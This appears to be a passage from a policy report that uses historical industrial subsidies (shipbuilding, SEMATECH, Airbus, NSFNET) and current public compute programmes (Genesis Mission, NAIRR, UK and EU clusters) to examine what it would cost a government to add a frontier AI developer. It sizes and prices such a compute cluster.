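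The programme was a poor investment if the aim was a profitable industry. Each dollar of subsidy added only 18 cents to the long-run profits of Chinese shipbuilders. Many of the new yards were inefficient and had no orders when demand collapsed, and the number of active Chinese yards fell by almost half between 2009 and 2020. But the government may have had other aims. Barwick and colleagues calculate that the larger fleet reduced freight costs and raised China's trade by about $144 billion a year, although the benefit to the country would be much smaller than the value of the extra trade. Some subsidised yards also built warships.

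### Paying for entry, output or research

The shipbuilding study separates the effects of different subsidies. The table gives the estimated spending on each type from 2006 to 2013. The last two columns come from simulations that run to 2050. For the profit figures, each subsidy was simulated alone.

| Subsidy | How the government paid it | Estimated spending | Share going to the more efficient half of yards | Profit gained per dollar |
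|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Cheap land, faster licences | $63 billion | 49% | 32 cents |
| Output | Cheap steel, export credit, loans to buyers | $23 billion | 82% | 50 cents |
| Investment | Cheap long-term loans, tax relief | $5 billion | 68% | 74 cents |

A yard could collect an entry subsidy before showing that it could build a ship efficiently. Yards received output subsidies only for ships they sold, so more of that money went to good builders. Investment subsidies helped firms that were willing to put in their own money, and the equipment they bought reduced their costs for years. Using all the subsidies together worked worst, because entry subsidies attracted weak yards and the other subsidies kept them in business.

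Judged by the number of competitors rather than by profit, the entry subsidies worked, at a cost of roughly $800 million for each extra yard. Adding competitors would be harder in frontier AI, because an inefficient yard can still sell an ordinary cargo ship, but a lab with an outdated model does not compete at the frontier. The case for supporting new labs is stronger in one respect, which is that they may have more to gain from experience. Barwick and colleagues found no evidence that yards' costs fell as they gained experience, because the technology was mature. AI developers still have a lot to learn from training models, so a subsidised lab might improve more than a subsidised shipyard did.

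Timing had a large effect too. In the simulations, a dollar of production and investment subsidy added 38 cents of profit if the government spent it in the boom of 2006–2008, but 70 cents in the slump that followed. During the boom, yards were already busy, so expansion was expensive. Yet China spent 90% of the money in the boom. AI developers were competing for chips, power and staff in 2026, so subsidies for more capacity would probably run into the same problem.

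Supporting only the strongest firms could also raise the return. If the government had supported only the 56 yards with the best prospects from 2014, each dollar would have added 71 cents of profit, compared with 37 cents if it had supported every yard. But only 31 of those yards were on its actual White List of 56, which favoured state-owned companies. A White List may improve efficiency, but it also makes it harder for newcomers to challenge the chosen firms.

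The shipbuilding study did not measure research subsidies, so the evidence on those must come from the wartime contracts and SEMATECH. An output subsidy helps a firm for as long as the government pays, whereas research can also help people who received no money, if they can learn about it. Others did learn about the wartime research, and new companies formed around the results. SEMATECH at first gave its members exclusive use of some knowledge and equipment, but it dropped or weakened these rules after a few years. If a government pays a frontier lab for research that the lab keeps secret, it is mostly helping that lab.

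### The supercomputer centres and NSFNET

In the early 1980s, most American academics could not use the fastest computers unless the Defense Department, the Energy Department or NASA funded their work. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds research across the sciences, began by buying time on existing machines. According to *Report of the Task Force* (Bement, Kollman and colleagues, 1995), the NSF bought over 5,000 hours for more than 200 projects at 80 institutions. It then founded four supercomputer centres in 1985 and a fifth in 1986.

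Researchers applied for time on the centres' supercomputers, and boards of experts judged the applications. The centres also trained people who had never used a supercomputer. Large companies could become partners. Giles reprints letters of support from ten firms that worked with the centre in Illinois, including Motorola, Caterpillar and the drug company Eli Lilly. These firms wanted to use computers in their own businesses and had no plans to compete with computer makers.

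Keeping the machines up to date was expensive. The Scientist's *Supercomputer Installations Gearing Up For Next Decade* reports that NSF renewed four centres for five years at about $14 million a year each, 40% more than before. The fifth, in Princeton, lost its funding after the company that supplied its computers closed in 1989. By 1995 the four remaining centres cost $70.9 million a year, according to the Computing Research Association. The task force recommended continuing the programme but expected NSF to support fewer leading sites because the budget was not growing fast enough.

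The network that connected the centres, NSFNET, had a much larger effect on the market. It began in 1986 as a slow link between six sites and was overloaded within a year. NSF then paid Merit, a consortium of Michigan universities, to build a faster one with IBM and the telephone company MCI. Merit's final report, *NSFNET*, puts NSF's cost at $57.9 million over seven and a half years. The state of Michigan added $5 million, and IBM and MCI contributed far more equipment and staff than they had promised.

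The US National Science Foundation (NSF) opened its network, NSFNET, to research and education generally, not only to supercomputer users. It paid for the national backbone and gave regional networks grants that covered only part of their costs. The number of connected networks rose from 217 in July 1988 to more than 50,000 in April 1995. IBM learned to build equipment for the internet's technical standards, and MCI learned to run a data network.

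The connected universities also became a ready market for new software. In 1993 staff at the Illinois supercomputer centre released Mosaic, a web browser that ordinary people could use. Some of them left to help found Netscape in 1994. The centre had been set up to give scientists computing time, so nobody had planned for it to start a new industry.

NSF's rules limited the backbone to research and education, so companies that wanted to carry business traffic had to build their own networks. In 1990 Merit, IBM and MCI set up an organisation to run the backbone, which also began to sell commercial connections. Other internet providers complained that the organisation was using a publicly funded network to compete with them. The complaint reached Congress, and NSF had to decide how to withdraw without giving its contractor control of the market.

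NSF proposed a new design in May 1993, as *Merit Retires NSFNET Backbone Service* notes. It would stop paying for a general backbone and keep only a very fast network for research. It also supported exchange points where competing companies could pass traffic to each other, and gave the regional networks temporary funding to buy service from commercial providers. Merit closed the old backbone in April 1995. Several companies then carried the traffic that one publicly funded network had carried.

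A public compute cluster has more in common with the supercomputer centres than with NSFNET. Each network that joined NSFNET made it more useful to the others, at least while there was spare capacity, whereas developers sharing a computer compete for its time. The centres dealt with this by dividing their time among many projects, which suited scientists but would not suit a lab that needed most of a machine for months. The centres gave many more people access to advanced computing, but they did not create new companies that could build supercomputers.

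### When does public money create a competitor?

| Case | Public money | Who received it | Effect on competition at home | Effect on foreign rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wartime research | Over $9 billion (2022 prices) | Universities and firms | New firms, especially in electronics | US moved ahead in funded fields |
| SEMATECH | About $800 million | Existing chipmakers | No clear effect on entry | Excluded at first, admitted later |
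| Airbus | $18 billion, by US count | A group of existing aircraft makers | European firms combined their efforts | Boeing gained a lasting competitor |
| ICL | About £57 million by 1973 | Newly merged computer makers | Fewer British makers | IBM stayed far ahead |
| TSMC | About $100 million for shares | A new company | Easier entry for chip designers | New customers and new competition |
| Chinese shipbuilding | $91 billion | Any yard, later a chosen list | Many new yards, often inefficient | South Korea and Japan lost share |

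SEMATECH and ICL were both formed from existing firms, which helps explain why neither clearly added domestic competitors. Cooperation may still have been worthwhile for the chipmakers, but a consortium that charges small companies proportionally more is poorly suited to encouraging entry. Research grants are more open when new firms can apply for them and others can use the results.

Airbus and TSMC entered markets with few strong competitors and sold mainly to customers who could buy elsewhere. Those customers' purchases gave the governments backing the two companies a better test of progress than officials could have devised. ICL's sales to government were a much weaker test because they were protected from competition. For a state-backed AI lab, the equivalent test would be whether private businesses, including foreign ones, choose its models without being required to.

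Airbus also shows how long support may have to last. Its governments financed one aircraft after another for decades, because a company with a single good model would soon have fallen behind. A new frontier lab would face the same problem, with much shorter intervals between models. With launch aid, the state gets its money back if a product sells well, but it also needs to be able to stop paying if the product does not. In the shipbuilding simulations, subsidies with a known end date did better than permanent ones, and the best length was three to five years. But those simulations covered a mature industry, and Airbus needed support for much longer.

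Entry also costs far more now. The four largest hyperscalers expect to spend about eight times as much on capital projects in 2026 as China spent on shipbuilding subsidies in eight years. Taiwan's $100 million, not adjusted for inflation since 1987, would cover less than two days of OpenAI's expected spending on compute in 2026. A government with a limited budget could still fund research that many developers can use, or pay for part of the supply chain that makes later entry cheaper, as TSMC did for chip designers. Funding a complete new frontier lab would take a commitment closer to the one governments made to Airbus, and would cost much more.

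## How large must a public compute cluster be to add a frontier developer?

A public compute cluster of 100,000 current accelerators could train one model close in size to the largest of 2026. A developer that also had to run experiments and serve users would need perhaps 330,000 to 780,000. If officials divided the 100,000-accelerator cluster among hundreds of projects, none could train a frontier model, so the rules for sharing a cluster matter as much as its size.

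### From chips to FLOP

Four numbers determine how much computing a training run gets:

FLOP = number of accelerators × peak speed per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. It is always below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other.

Suppose a government buys 100,000 accelerators, each with a peak speed of 2 × 10^15 FLOP per second, slightly slower than Nvidia's B200, and runs them at 40% utilisation. Together they perform 8 × 10^19 FLOP per second, which is 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP a day, or 6.2 × 10^26 in 90 days.

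According to Our World in Data, the largest training run with a public estimate used about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The cluster would need 136 days to match it. The true record may be higher, because about half of notable models, including many of the newest leading ones, have no estimate.

These figures depend heavily on utilisation. *Thomson* (2026), which describes a project to adapt existing models for national use, reports 85% in one stage of training and 56% in another. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume only 15–35% for the main stages of training at two Chinese labs, whose chips have slower memory and connections. At 20% utilisation, the cluster would take nine months to match GPT-6 Astra.

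A public cluster would also have to keep pace with frontier language models, whose training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. If that continues, the largest run of September 2027 will use 4.7 × 10^27 FLOP, which would take the cluster almost two years. Developers can train for longer to make up for a shortage of chips, and Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in the size of training runs since 2018 to longer training. But a model that takes two years to train will probably be outdated by the time it is finished.

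### One developer or 300 projects?

The table divides the cluster's 90-day output equally among different numbers of projects. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train.

| Projects | FLOP for each | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.2 × 10^26 | Two-thirds of GPT-6 Astra |
| 3 | 2.1 × 10^26 | Ten times GPT-4 |
| 10 | 6.2 × 10^25 | Three times GPT-4 |
| 300 | 2.1 × 10^24 | A tenth of GPT-4 |

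One three-hundredth of the cluster would still be enough to train Thomson's larger model four times, at 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP each. Better methods also reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability, and Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that it halves every eight months. On that trend, a tenth of GPT-4's compute has been enough to match GPT-4 since about mid-2025. The cluster could therefore support 300 respectable models, but they would all be years behind the frontier.

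Public programmes usually spread their computing widely, as the American supercomputer centres did. The pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) supported about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026). To add a frontier developer, officials would have to give most of a cluster to one or two applicants and turn away hundreds of others. This would be harder to defend politically and would waste much more if they chose badly.

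Allocating the compute in stages would reduce that risk. For example, 30 teams could share the cluster for the first 30 days, each getting about a third of GPT-4's compute. The two with the best results could then share it for 60 days, each getting ten times GPT-4's compute. Small models do not always predict how well a method works at a larger scale, but officials would learn more from them than from a written application.

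Written applications also favour some institutions over others. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026) warns that allocation rules can benefit those that already have money and administrative staff. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) recommends clear eligibility criteria, independent review and priority for uses in the public interest. Independent review would help an unknown start-up applying against a famous university, but priority for public-interest uses might not, since a hospital project would often have a better claim than a company trying to compete with OpenAI.

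### What a training run leaves out

Labs spend most of their research compute on work that never becomes a product. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took 10% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, 12% of Z.ai's and 23% of MiniMax's. The rest paid for experiments, data generated by other models, and models they never released. A lab that follows others may be able to skip some experiments, which could explain MiniMax's higher share. But Z.ai is also a follower, and its share is close to OpenAI's.

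The experiments matter because size alone doesn't guarantee a good model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but testers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Some observers suspect Grok 4 lacked its competitors' improvements in method.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from scores, can occupy a cluster for much longer than the same number of FLOP would in the rest of training. The model has to generate long answers before it can learn from them, and chips usually run well below their peak speed during generation. Denain and Wu assume lower utilisation for this stage than for the rest of training.

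Serving users also takes compute. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving users in 2025, according to Epoch AI. A new developer would start with few users, but it would need many more to survive without permanent public support.

These shares give a rough estimate of how large a cluster a complete developer needs. The table's estimates are for a developer that trains one model as large as GPT-6 Astra each year, on the same chips at 40% utilisation, and uses as much compute for customers as for research.

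| Accelerators needed all year for | If final runs take 23% of research compute | If final runs take 10% |
|---|---|---|
| The final run | 37,000 | 37,000 |
| The final run and other research | 165,000 | 390,000 |
| Research and users | 330,000 | 780,000 |

The higher figure is close to what OpenAI used. Its 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 had about the same peak speed as 860,000 of these accelerators. The lower figure is more plausible for a follower that learns from other labs' published work. Neither figure allows for growth, and a developer that wanted to match the next generation of models would need more or faster chips within a year.

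### Price, power and yearly cost

Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster of 100,000 accelerators would cost $3–5 billion and need 130–180 megawatts of electricity. The low end of that price range looks too optimistic. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, Nvidia's H100 cost $34,000 when it came out in 2022, and flagship chips have become more expensive with each generation. Even at the H100's 2022 price, 100,000 chips would cost $3.4 billion before networks, buildings or cooling.

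Epoch AI estimates a typical purchase price of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. Its model puts the yearly cost at $8.5 million per megawatt. The yearly figure spreads the purchase price over the equipment's life, so adding the two would count the purchase price twice. The table assumes 150 megawatts of server power for every 100,000 accelerators. The last row assumes that computing makes up 58% of spending, the middle of the 54–62% range Epoch AI found for leading AI companies.

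| | 100,000 accelerators | 330,000 | 780,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server power | 150 MW | 500 MW | 1,170 MW |
| Purchase price | $6.6 billion | $22 billion | $51 billion |
| Yearly cost of the cluster | $1.3 billion | $4.2 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Yearly cost of a developer, with staff and data | $2.2 billion | $7 billion | $17 billion |

Electricity is a small part of the cost. At the American industrial prices in Epoch AI's model, the smallest cluster's electricity would cost about $90 million a year. How long the chips last affects the annual cost far more. The smallest cluster would cost about $2 billion a year if the government replaced the chips after three years, but about $1.1 billion if they lasted seven.

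Seven years is too long to use the same chips for frontier work. Epoch AI found that the last frontier model trained on a leading chip was published a median of 3.9 years after the chip's release. That period starts when the chip goes on sale, so a government that takes two years to choose a site and build a cluster loses about half of it. Epoch AI also found that the record computing capacity of a single data centre has doubled every seven months. At that rate, a cluster designed to match the largest would have about a tenth of the record capacity two years later.

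The clusters' costs are large for a research budget but modest for the industry. Congress approved $30 million for NAIRR in fiscal year 2026, which would pay for about nine days of the smallest cluster. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about what the largest cluster in the table would cost for a whole year.

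### Who benefits from each design?

Renting is cheaper than owning if the government needs the machines only briefly. The smallest cluster has the peak speed of about 200,000 H100s. Denain and Wu assume that chips of that kind rent for $1.50–3.00 an hour each, so renting that much compute for 90 days would cost $0.65–1.3 billion. Owning becomes cheaper if the government can keep the cluster busy for more than roughly three to six months a year. The comparison is rough because newer chips do more work per dollar and rental prices have risen since the period the estimate covers.

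Like vouchers, renting mainly benefits cloud companies, but it lets a government change chips or stop paying when a project fails. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)* (2025) finds cloud services too expensive for leading-edge research, though attractive for short bursts of heavy use. Owning a cluster secures access for years, which could help a new lab attract researchers and investors, but it leaves the state with ageing equipment if no suitable lab appears.

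A government can own a compute cluster and leave some of the work to others. *The National Security Case for Public AI*, a paper from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, argues for AI infrastructure that the government owns and operates with its own experts. Lockwood, an engineer who has worked on government supercomputers, replies that the government could not hire such experts cheaply and that the Energy Department's successful machines depend on contractors. Two supercomputers planned for Los Alamos will also depend on contractors. Hewlett Packard Enterprise will build them with Nvidia's technology, and the laboratory expects full deployment in 2027 and 2028, according to the Department of Energy's *NNSA, LANL Codesign Next-Gen Supercomputers with Tech Partners* (2026). Lockwood's objection is therefore stronger against a government that tries to train frontier models with its own staff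 than against one that lets an outside lab use a public machine.

One large cluster favours a developer training a single big model. Ten clusters of 10,000 accelerators would suit universities better, because each region could choose its own projects and more local engineers would learn to run large machines. Developers can spread a training run over several sites, but they need fast links and software that tolerates delays. The European Union plans four or five sites of about 100,000 processors each, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. By the lower estimate above, these sites could jointly support a complete developer, but only if they worked together and most of their computing time went to one lab.

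Grants to researchers spread knowledge, as the wartime research contracts did, but they rarely produce a frontier model. Industry made nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, and *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* reports that Epoch AI found none from academia. Grants to start-ups are more likely to add a competitor, especially if the company can keep the same machines for several generations of models. But a successful start-up might sell itself to a larger lab, so that the public money ends up strengthening an existing firm. The government could make the company repay the grant if that happened.

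Requiring developers to publish their weights would let more people benefit from the cluster. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) argues that shared models and pooled computing would let researchers study a model's internal workings without paying to host it. Other companies could adapt the model, and cloud providers could earn money by running it. Publishing the weights could also allow a smaller cluster, because outside companies would serve many of the users, who accounted for half of the accelerators in the earlier calculation.

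The same condition makes it harder for the developer to make money, since competitors can sell its model without paying for the research. Foreign developers can use it too. Delaying publication by six months would give the developer time to earn some revenue, and researchers would still get a fairly recent model. A delay is probably better if the government wants a lasting commercial competitor, while immediate publication makes more sense if the aim is to help universities and small firms.

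### Competition for chips and power

A public cluster adds demand for chips without immediately adding to the supply. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) found that chip production had become the main limit on new AI computing. TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips, and a new factory takes two to four years to build. Customers had reserved all the capacity of one TSMC factory in Arizona before construction began. Memory is also scarce. The Economist's *The supply-chain crunch taking a byte out of AI* reports that all three big producers had sold most of their 2026 supply.

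When supply is fixed, chips for a public cluster have to come from other buyers. For example, suppliers might be able to make a million chips this year and sell them all to private buyers at $40,000 each, for a total of $40 billion. If the government then orders 100,000, the price has to rise until private buyers give up that many. If private buyers still spend $40 billion in total, they get 900,000 chips at about $44,400 each. The government pays $4.4 billion, which raises the suppliers' revenue by the same amount without increasing the number of chips they make.

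These numbers are invented, but they show why the first gains may go to chip sellers. If private buyers instead cut their orders sharply as soon as prices rose, the price would increase less and sellers would gain less, but the public cluster would still displace 100,000 private chips. Long-term contracts protect the largest companies from some of the effect, so the buyers who lose out may be smaller cloud companies, start-ups and universities, some of which the cluster was meant to help.

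One cluster of 100,000 accelerators would probably have little effect on world chip prices. Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped computing power equal to about two million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The public cluster would have a tenth of that computing power. A cluster for a complete developer would affect prices more, as would several governments buying at once. The hourly price of AI chips had already risen by about 30% in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

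CNAS wants Congress to increase NAIRR's funding because rising prices could exclude researchers. During a shortage, that money would mostly shift computing from companies to researchers rather than increase the total supply. This may still be worthwhile, since researchers study questions that companies neglect, but officials should not count the whole cluster as new national capacity.

A government could reduce crowding out by ordering several years ahead. TSMC and the memory companies have been cautious about building factories because they fear demand will collapse, and a firm government commitment to buy chips in 2029 would slightly reduce that risk. The government would then have to accept the chips even if private demand had fallen and it could buy others more cheaply.

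Electricity raises the same problem locally. Quartz (2026) reports that companies expected to open five data centres of at least a gigawatt each in 2026. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators needs less than a fifth of a gigawatt and would be much easier to place. With cooling, the 780,000-accelerator version would need more power than a large nuclear reactor produces. If officials moved it to the front of the queue for a grid connection, a private data centre or a factory would have to wait longer. Building a new power station for the cluster would avoid some of this delay, but turbines and transformers are also scarce.

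## Who has gained from the public compute clusters built so far?

Scientists and chip makers have gained most from the public compute clusters built so far. Universities and small companies have trained useful models on them, but no developer has trained a frontier model on one.

### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025. He ordered the Department of Energy to connect its supercomputers, scientific data and AI tools in one platform, aiming to double the productivity of American research within a decade. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that the mission had no defined budget at first. In July 2026 the administration announced more than $5 billion in commitments from over 15 agencies.

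The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes the contributions as research awards, funding opportunities, datasets and research facilities. The total is therefore not a budget for computers, and part of it may be the value of things the government already had. The research ranges from childhood cancer and the electricity grid to components for nuclear weapons.

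The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026) reports 297 projects in the first year. Twelve of the larger ones share $159 million, or about $13 million each, enough for less than four days on a cluster of 100,000 accelerators. Universities and national laboratories lead at least eight of the twelve. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a private company, leads another, which will simulate the company's experimental fusion device. These projects apply AI to particular scientific problems and do not compete with general-purpose models such as Claude or GPT-6.

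### Who owns, supplies and uses the machines?

Lux, the first supercomputer built for the mission, opened in November 2026 at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee (Amir, 2026, *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*). It is one of two machines in a $1 billion deal between the chip maker AMD and the Department of Energy, according to Roach (2026, *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*). AMD supplies the chips and pays part of the cost. The laboratory's computing centre, OLCF, runs Lux for the department.

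Genesis projects get half the computing time on Lux, and paying users get the other half. AMD uses some of the paid half to develop and test its products, and offers some to partners it chooses. Lockwood understands that AMD buys this time at roughly what it costs to provide. AMD therefore gets a large customer and a place to improve its software at full scale. Nvidia dominates the market for AI chips, so Lux may do more for competition among chip makers than among labs.

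Lux is also open to companies that want a lot of computing for a short time. They must buy at least 175,000 node-hours every six months (a node is a server with eight accelerators), which is enough to run 3,200 accelerators for 18 days. At 40% utilisation, using the fast 8-bit arithmetic behind OLCF's performance figures, that is about half the compute OpenAI used for GPT-4. One likely user is Arena Physica, which wants to train a model that predicts electromagnetic fields to help engineers design chips and communications equipment (EconoTimes, *Arena Physica Plans Heaviside Training on AMD-Powered Lux*, 2026). It has not said when it will start or how much time on Lux it has.

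The whole of Lux is about as fast as 10,000 H100s, which is less than 1% of the computing power OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Most of the other machines are larger but unfinished.

| Machine | Laboratory | Accelerators | Main use | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lux | Oak Ridge | 4,000 from AMD | Genesis projects and paying users | Opened November 2026 |
| Discovery | Oak Ridge | From AMD, number unpublished | Science | Due in 2028 |
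| Equinox | Argonne | 10,000 from Nvidia | Science | Originally due in 2026 |
| Solstice | Argonne | 100,000 from Nvidia | Science | No published date |
| Mission | Los Alamos | From Nvidia, number unpublished | Classified national security work | Due in 2027 |
| Vision | Los Alamos | From Nvidia, number unpublished | AI and other research | Due by 2028 |

These dates may slip. Lux was originally due to open in early 2026 but was still under construction in July, according to StorageReview's *AMD's Lux Becomes the First Genesis Mission Supercomputer*. HPE (2025), which will build the two Los Alamos machines, says they are part of a $370 million government investment. Los Alamos National Laboratory will use Mission only for classified work, so outside developers will not benefit from it.

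Solstice is the only one of these machines with enough announced capacity to train a model close to the frontier. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* (2025) said that scientists would use Solstice and Equinox to train new frontier models for open science, and that construction of Equinox would begin immediately. But in mid-2026 Argonne National Laboratory's *Next-Generation AI Systems* still described both machines as "in the planning stages".

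Lockwood points out that it is also unclear who will pay for Solstice. The department has spoken only of "shared investments and shared computing power" with industry. If Oracle pays for most of the machine and keeps most of the computing time, the project will mainly give an existing hyperscaler another data centre. Solstice could help a newcomer only if the government controlled most of the computing time and gave it to one developer.

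### What do AI companies give and receive?

Companies have pledged $2.5 billion to the Genesis Mission in computing, model access and tokens (the units of text by which labs charge for their models), according to Wilkinson (2026) in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among 24 organisations that signed agreements with the Department of Energy in December 2025. Microsoft promised $60 million, according to Burt (2026) in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*. Two-thirds of this is credit for Microsoft's own cloud and AI services over three years, and the rest is technical help.

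Such gifts cost the companies less than the headline figure if that figure is based on list prices. Anthropic's computing costs for serving customers were only about 15% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. Researchers can spend Microsoft's credits only with Microsoft, so some may remain customers when the credits run out.

In return, the companies may gain access to unusual data. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* explains that the national laboratories hold decades of experimental results and can create more by simulating nuclear reactions or the ageing of materials. Little of this is on the internet, and AI developers are running short of good new training data. Los Alamos already runs OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado, an earlier supercomputer. How much a company gains depends on whether its agreement lets it train on the laboratories' data or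 only lets scientists use its models.

This cooperation also creates security risks. CSIS warns that each additional partner gives hackers another way in, and that an attempt to steal an AI company's secrets from a shared system could look like spying on nuclear weapons. A government might then respond far more strongly than it would to ordinary commercial theft.

### Did the money come from other research?

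Some of the $5 billion for new AI awards was probably shifted from other spending. Kovac reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress the money would come from the National Science Foundation (NSF), NASA and other agencies. Total federal research funding is due to fall in 2027, and an agency with a shrinking budget must either cut something else to pay for new AI awards or relabel AI research it had already planned. The White House gave no breakdown, so the size of the shift is unclear.

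Darío Gil, the Energy Department official who leads the mission, disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to it (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). But he can answer only for his own department. At the July hearing, lawmakers also asked Kratsios about nearly $1 billion of NSF grants that the administration had held up, and he said he did not know the details. Genesis may be unrelated to that delay, but scientists in other fields have reason to resent a large AI programme introduced during cuts.

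Congress has been reluctant to pay more. Wilkinson reports that both chambers rejected a $1.2 billion request for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office. A Senate committee has proposed at most $468 million for Genesis work across three offices. Gil says a lack of funding limits the mission. Without new money, the mission will depend more on gifts from companies and on deals like the one for Lux.

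### The National AI Research Resource

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) serves a wider range of researchers than the Genesis Mission but has much less money. In 2023 a federal task force proposed spending $2.6 billion on it over six years. The NSF began a pilot in January 2024, relying on existing government supercomputers and donations. Nvidia promised $30 million of computing and software, and Microsoft promised $20 million of cloud credits.

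Congress approved $30 million for NAIRR for fiscal year 2026, about 7% of the yearly average in the task force's plan. Still, many of the roughly 900 teams in the pilot would have struggled to pay for the same computing on their own, so NAIRR has widened access to research, but it has not added a frontier developer.

A more concentrated American grant went to the Allen Institute for AI, a research non-profit in Seattle. In August 2025 the NSF and Nvidia promised it $152 million, about half from each, to build fully open models for scientists. That could fund one capable team for several years, but it would cover little more than a day of the compute spending OpenAI expected in 2026.

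### Britain's AI Research Resource

Britain's AI Research Resource began with two machines. The larger, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia accelerators and cost £225 million. It opened fully in July 2025, less than two years after the government announced it. Dawn, in Cambridge, has about a thousand Intel accelerators. Researchers and small companies apply for time on both machines, and UK AISI uses Isambard-AI to study the safety of advanced models.

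British plans for public compute have been unstable. In August 2024 a new government cancelled £1.3 billion of computing projects, including an £800 million supercomputer in Edinburgh, saying its predecessor had not funded them. In June 2025 it revived the Edinburgh project with up to £750 million. Because the supercomputer was out of the government's plans for ten months, a company could not have relied on it when deciding where to train its next model.

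The government now wants to increase the capacity of the AI Research Resource twentyfold by 2030. That would give Britain the equivalent of very roughly 110,000 H100s, or 6% of what OpenAI used at the end of 2025. This would be a large increase for British science, but the leading labs will also have grown a great deal by then.

### Europe's AI factories

The European Union has selected 19 AI factories, which are mostly public supercomputing centres with staff who help companies use AI. Start-ups and other small companies can get free computing time for research and development. The EU's faster application route offers up to 50,000 accelerator-hours, or about 7 × 10^22 FLOP on H100-class chips. That is enough to adapt an existing model or train a small one. Larger projects face a longer review.

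The biggest machine in the programme, JUPITER in western Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia accelerators. It cost around €500 million to build and run, and opened in September 2025. The next large machine, LUMI-AI in Finland, will cost €387.8 million and is due in 2027, according to Rißka, in *LUMI AI Factory*. Its main supplier is Bull, a computer maker that the French state recently renationalised, as Kelly (2026) reports in *EuroHPC selects Bull to lead €387m Lumi-AI supercomputer contract*. Bull will assemble the machine, but the most valuable parts, the processors and accelerators, will come from AMD, an American company.

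The planned gigafactories would be much larger, with about 100,000 accelerators each. The European Commission wants to raise €20 billion for up to five of them, with private investors paying most of the cost. By June 2025 it had received 76 expressions of interest covering 60 possible sites. It missed its target of opening the formal competition by the end of 2025, and no gigafactory had opened by early December 2026. Private investors will want paying customers, so these sites may be run more like ordinary cloud companies than research centres.

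### What have developers trained on public clusters?

Training compute gives a simple way to compare publicly supported models with the frontier. For an ordinary language model it is approximately:

FLOP = 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

The six in the formula is made up of about two operations per weight to process each token and four more to work out how to adjust the weight. The table applies the formula to four models trained on public clusters and to Google's PaLM, whose size and amount of training data are public. For the other largest known models of the same period, it uses Epoch AI's estimates.

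| Model and year | Public machine | Weights | Training tokens | FLOP | Largest known model then | Share of its compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, 2022 | Jean Zay, France | 176 billion | 366 billion | 3.9 × 10^23 | PaLM, 2.5 × 10^24 | 15% |
| Poro, 2024 | LUMI, Finland | 34 billion | 1 trillion | 2.1 × 10^23 | Gemini Ultra, 5 × 10^25 | 0.4% |
| TildeOpen, 2025 | LUMI, Finland | 30 billion | 2 trillion | 3.6 × 10^23 | Grok 4, 5 × 10^26 | 0.07% |
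| Apertus, 2025 | Alps, Switzerland | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | Grok 4, 5 × 10^26 | 1.3% |

BLOOM came closest to the frontier of its day. The company Hugging Face led more than a thousand researchers, most of them volunteers, in developing it. The French government provided 384 accelerators for about three and a half months, a grant worth roughly €3 million. BLOOM used slightly more compute than GPT-3 had two years earlier but did worse in Stanford University's broad tests of English-language ability. One reason may be that its developers divided the training data among 46 human languages.

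Each Genesis project may get little computing power. If the mission divided its half of Lux equally among 297 projects, each would receive about 4 × 10^23 FLOP a year, enough to train BLOOM once. But some projects will need much more than others, and many will use different machines.

Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025. They used 16 times as much compute as BLOOM's developers, but the largest known training run had grown about 200-fold between the two models. Apertus was trained on up to 4,096 of the roughly 10,000 accelerators in the Alps supercomputer. A full year on the whole machine would have provided only about a quarter of Grok 4's compute, so the Swiss could not have reached the frontier just by giving Apertus a larger share of the machine's time.

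The Apertus team published the model's training data, code and intermediate versions as well as the finished weights, so that other researchers could study how it learned. The team also excluded websites whose owners had objected to AI training. No leading lab offers all of this for its best models. Apertus has widened access to research even though few businesses would choose it over a frontier model for difficult work.

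### Have any of these developers become competitors?

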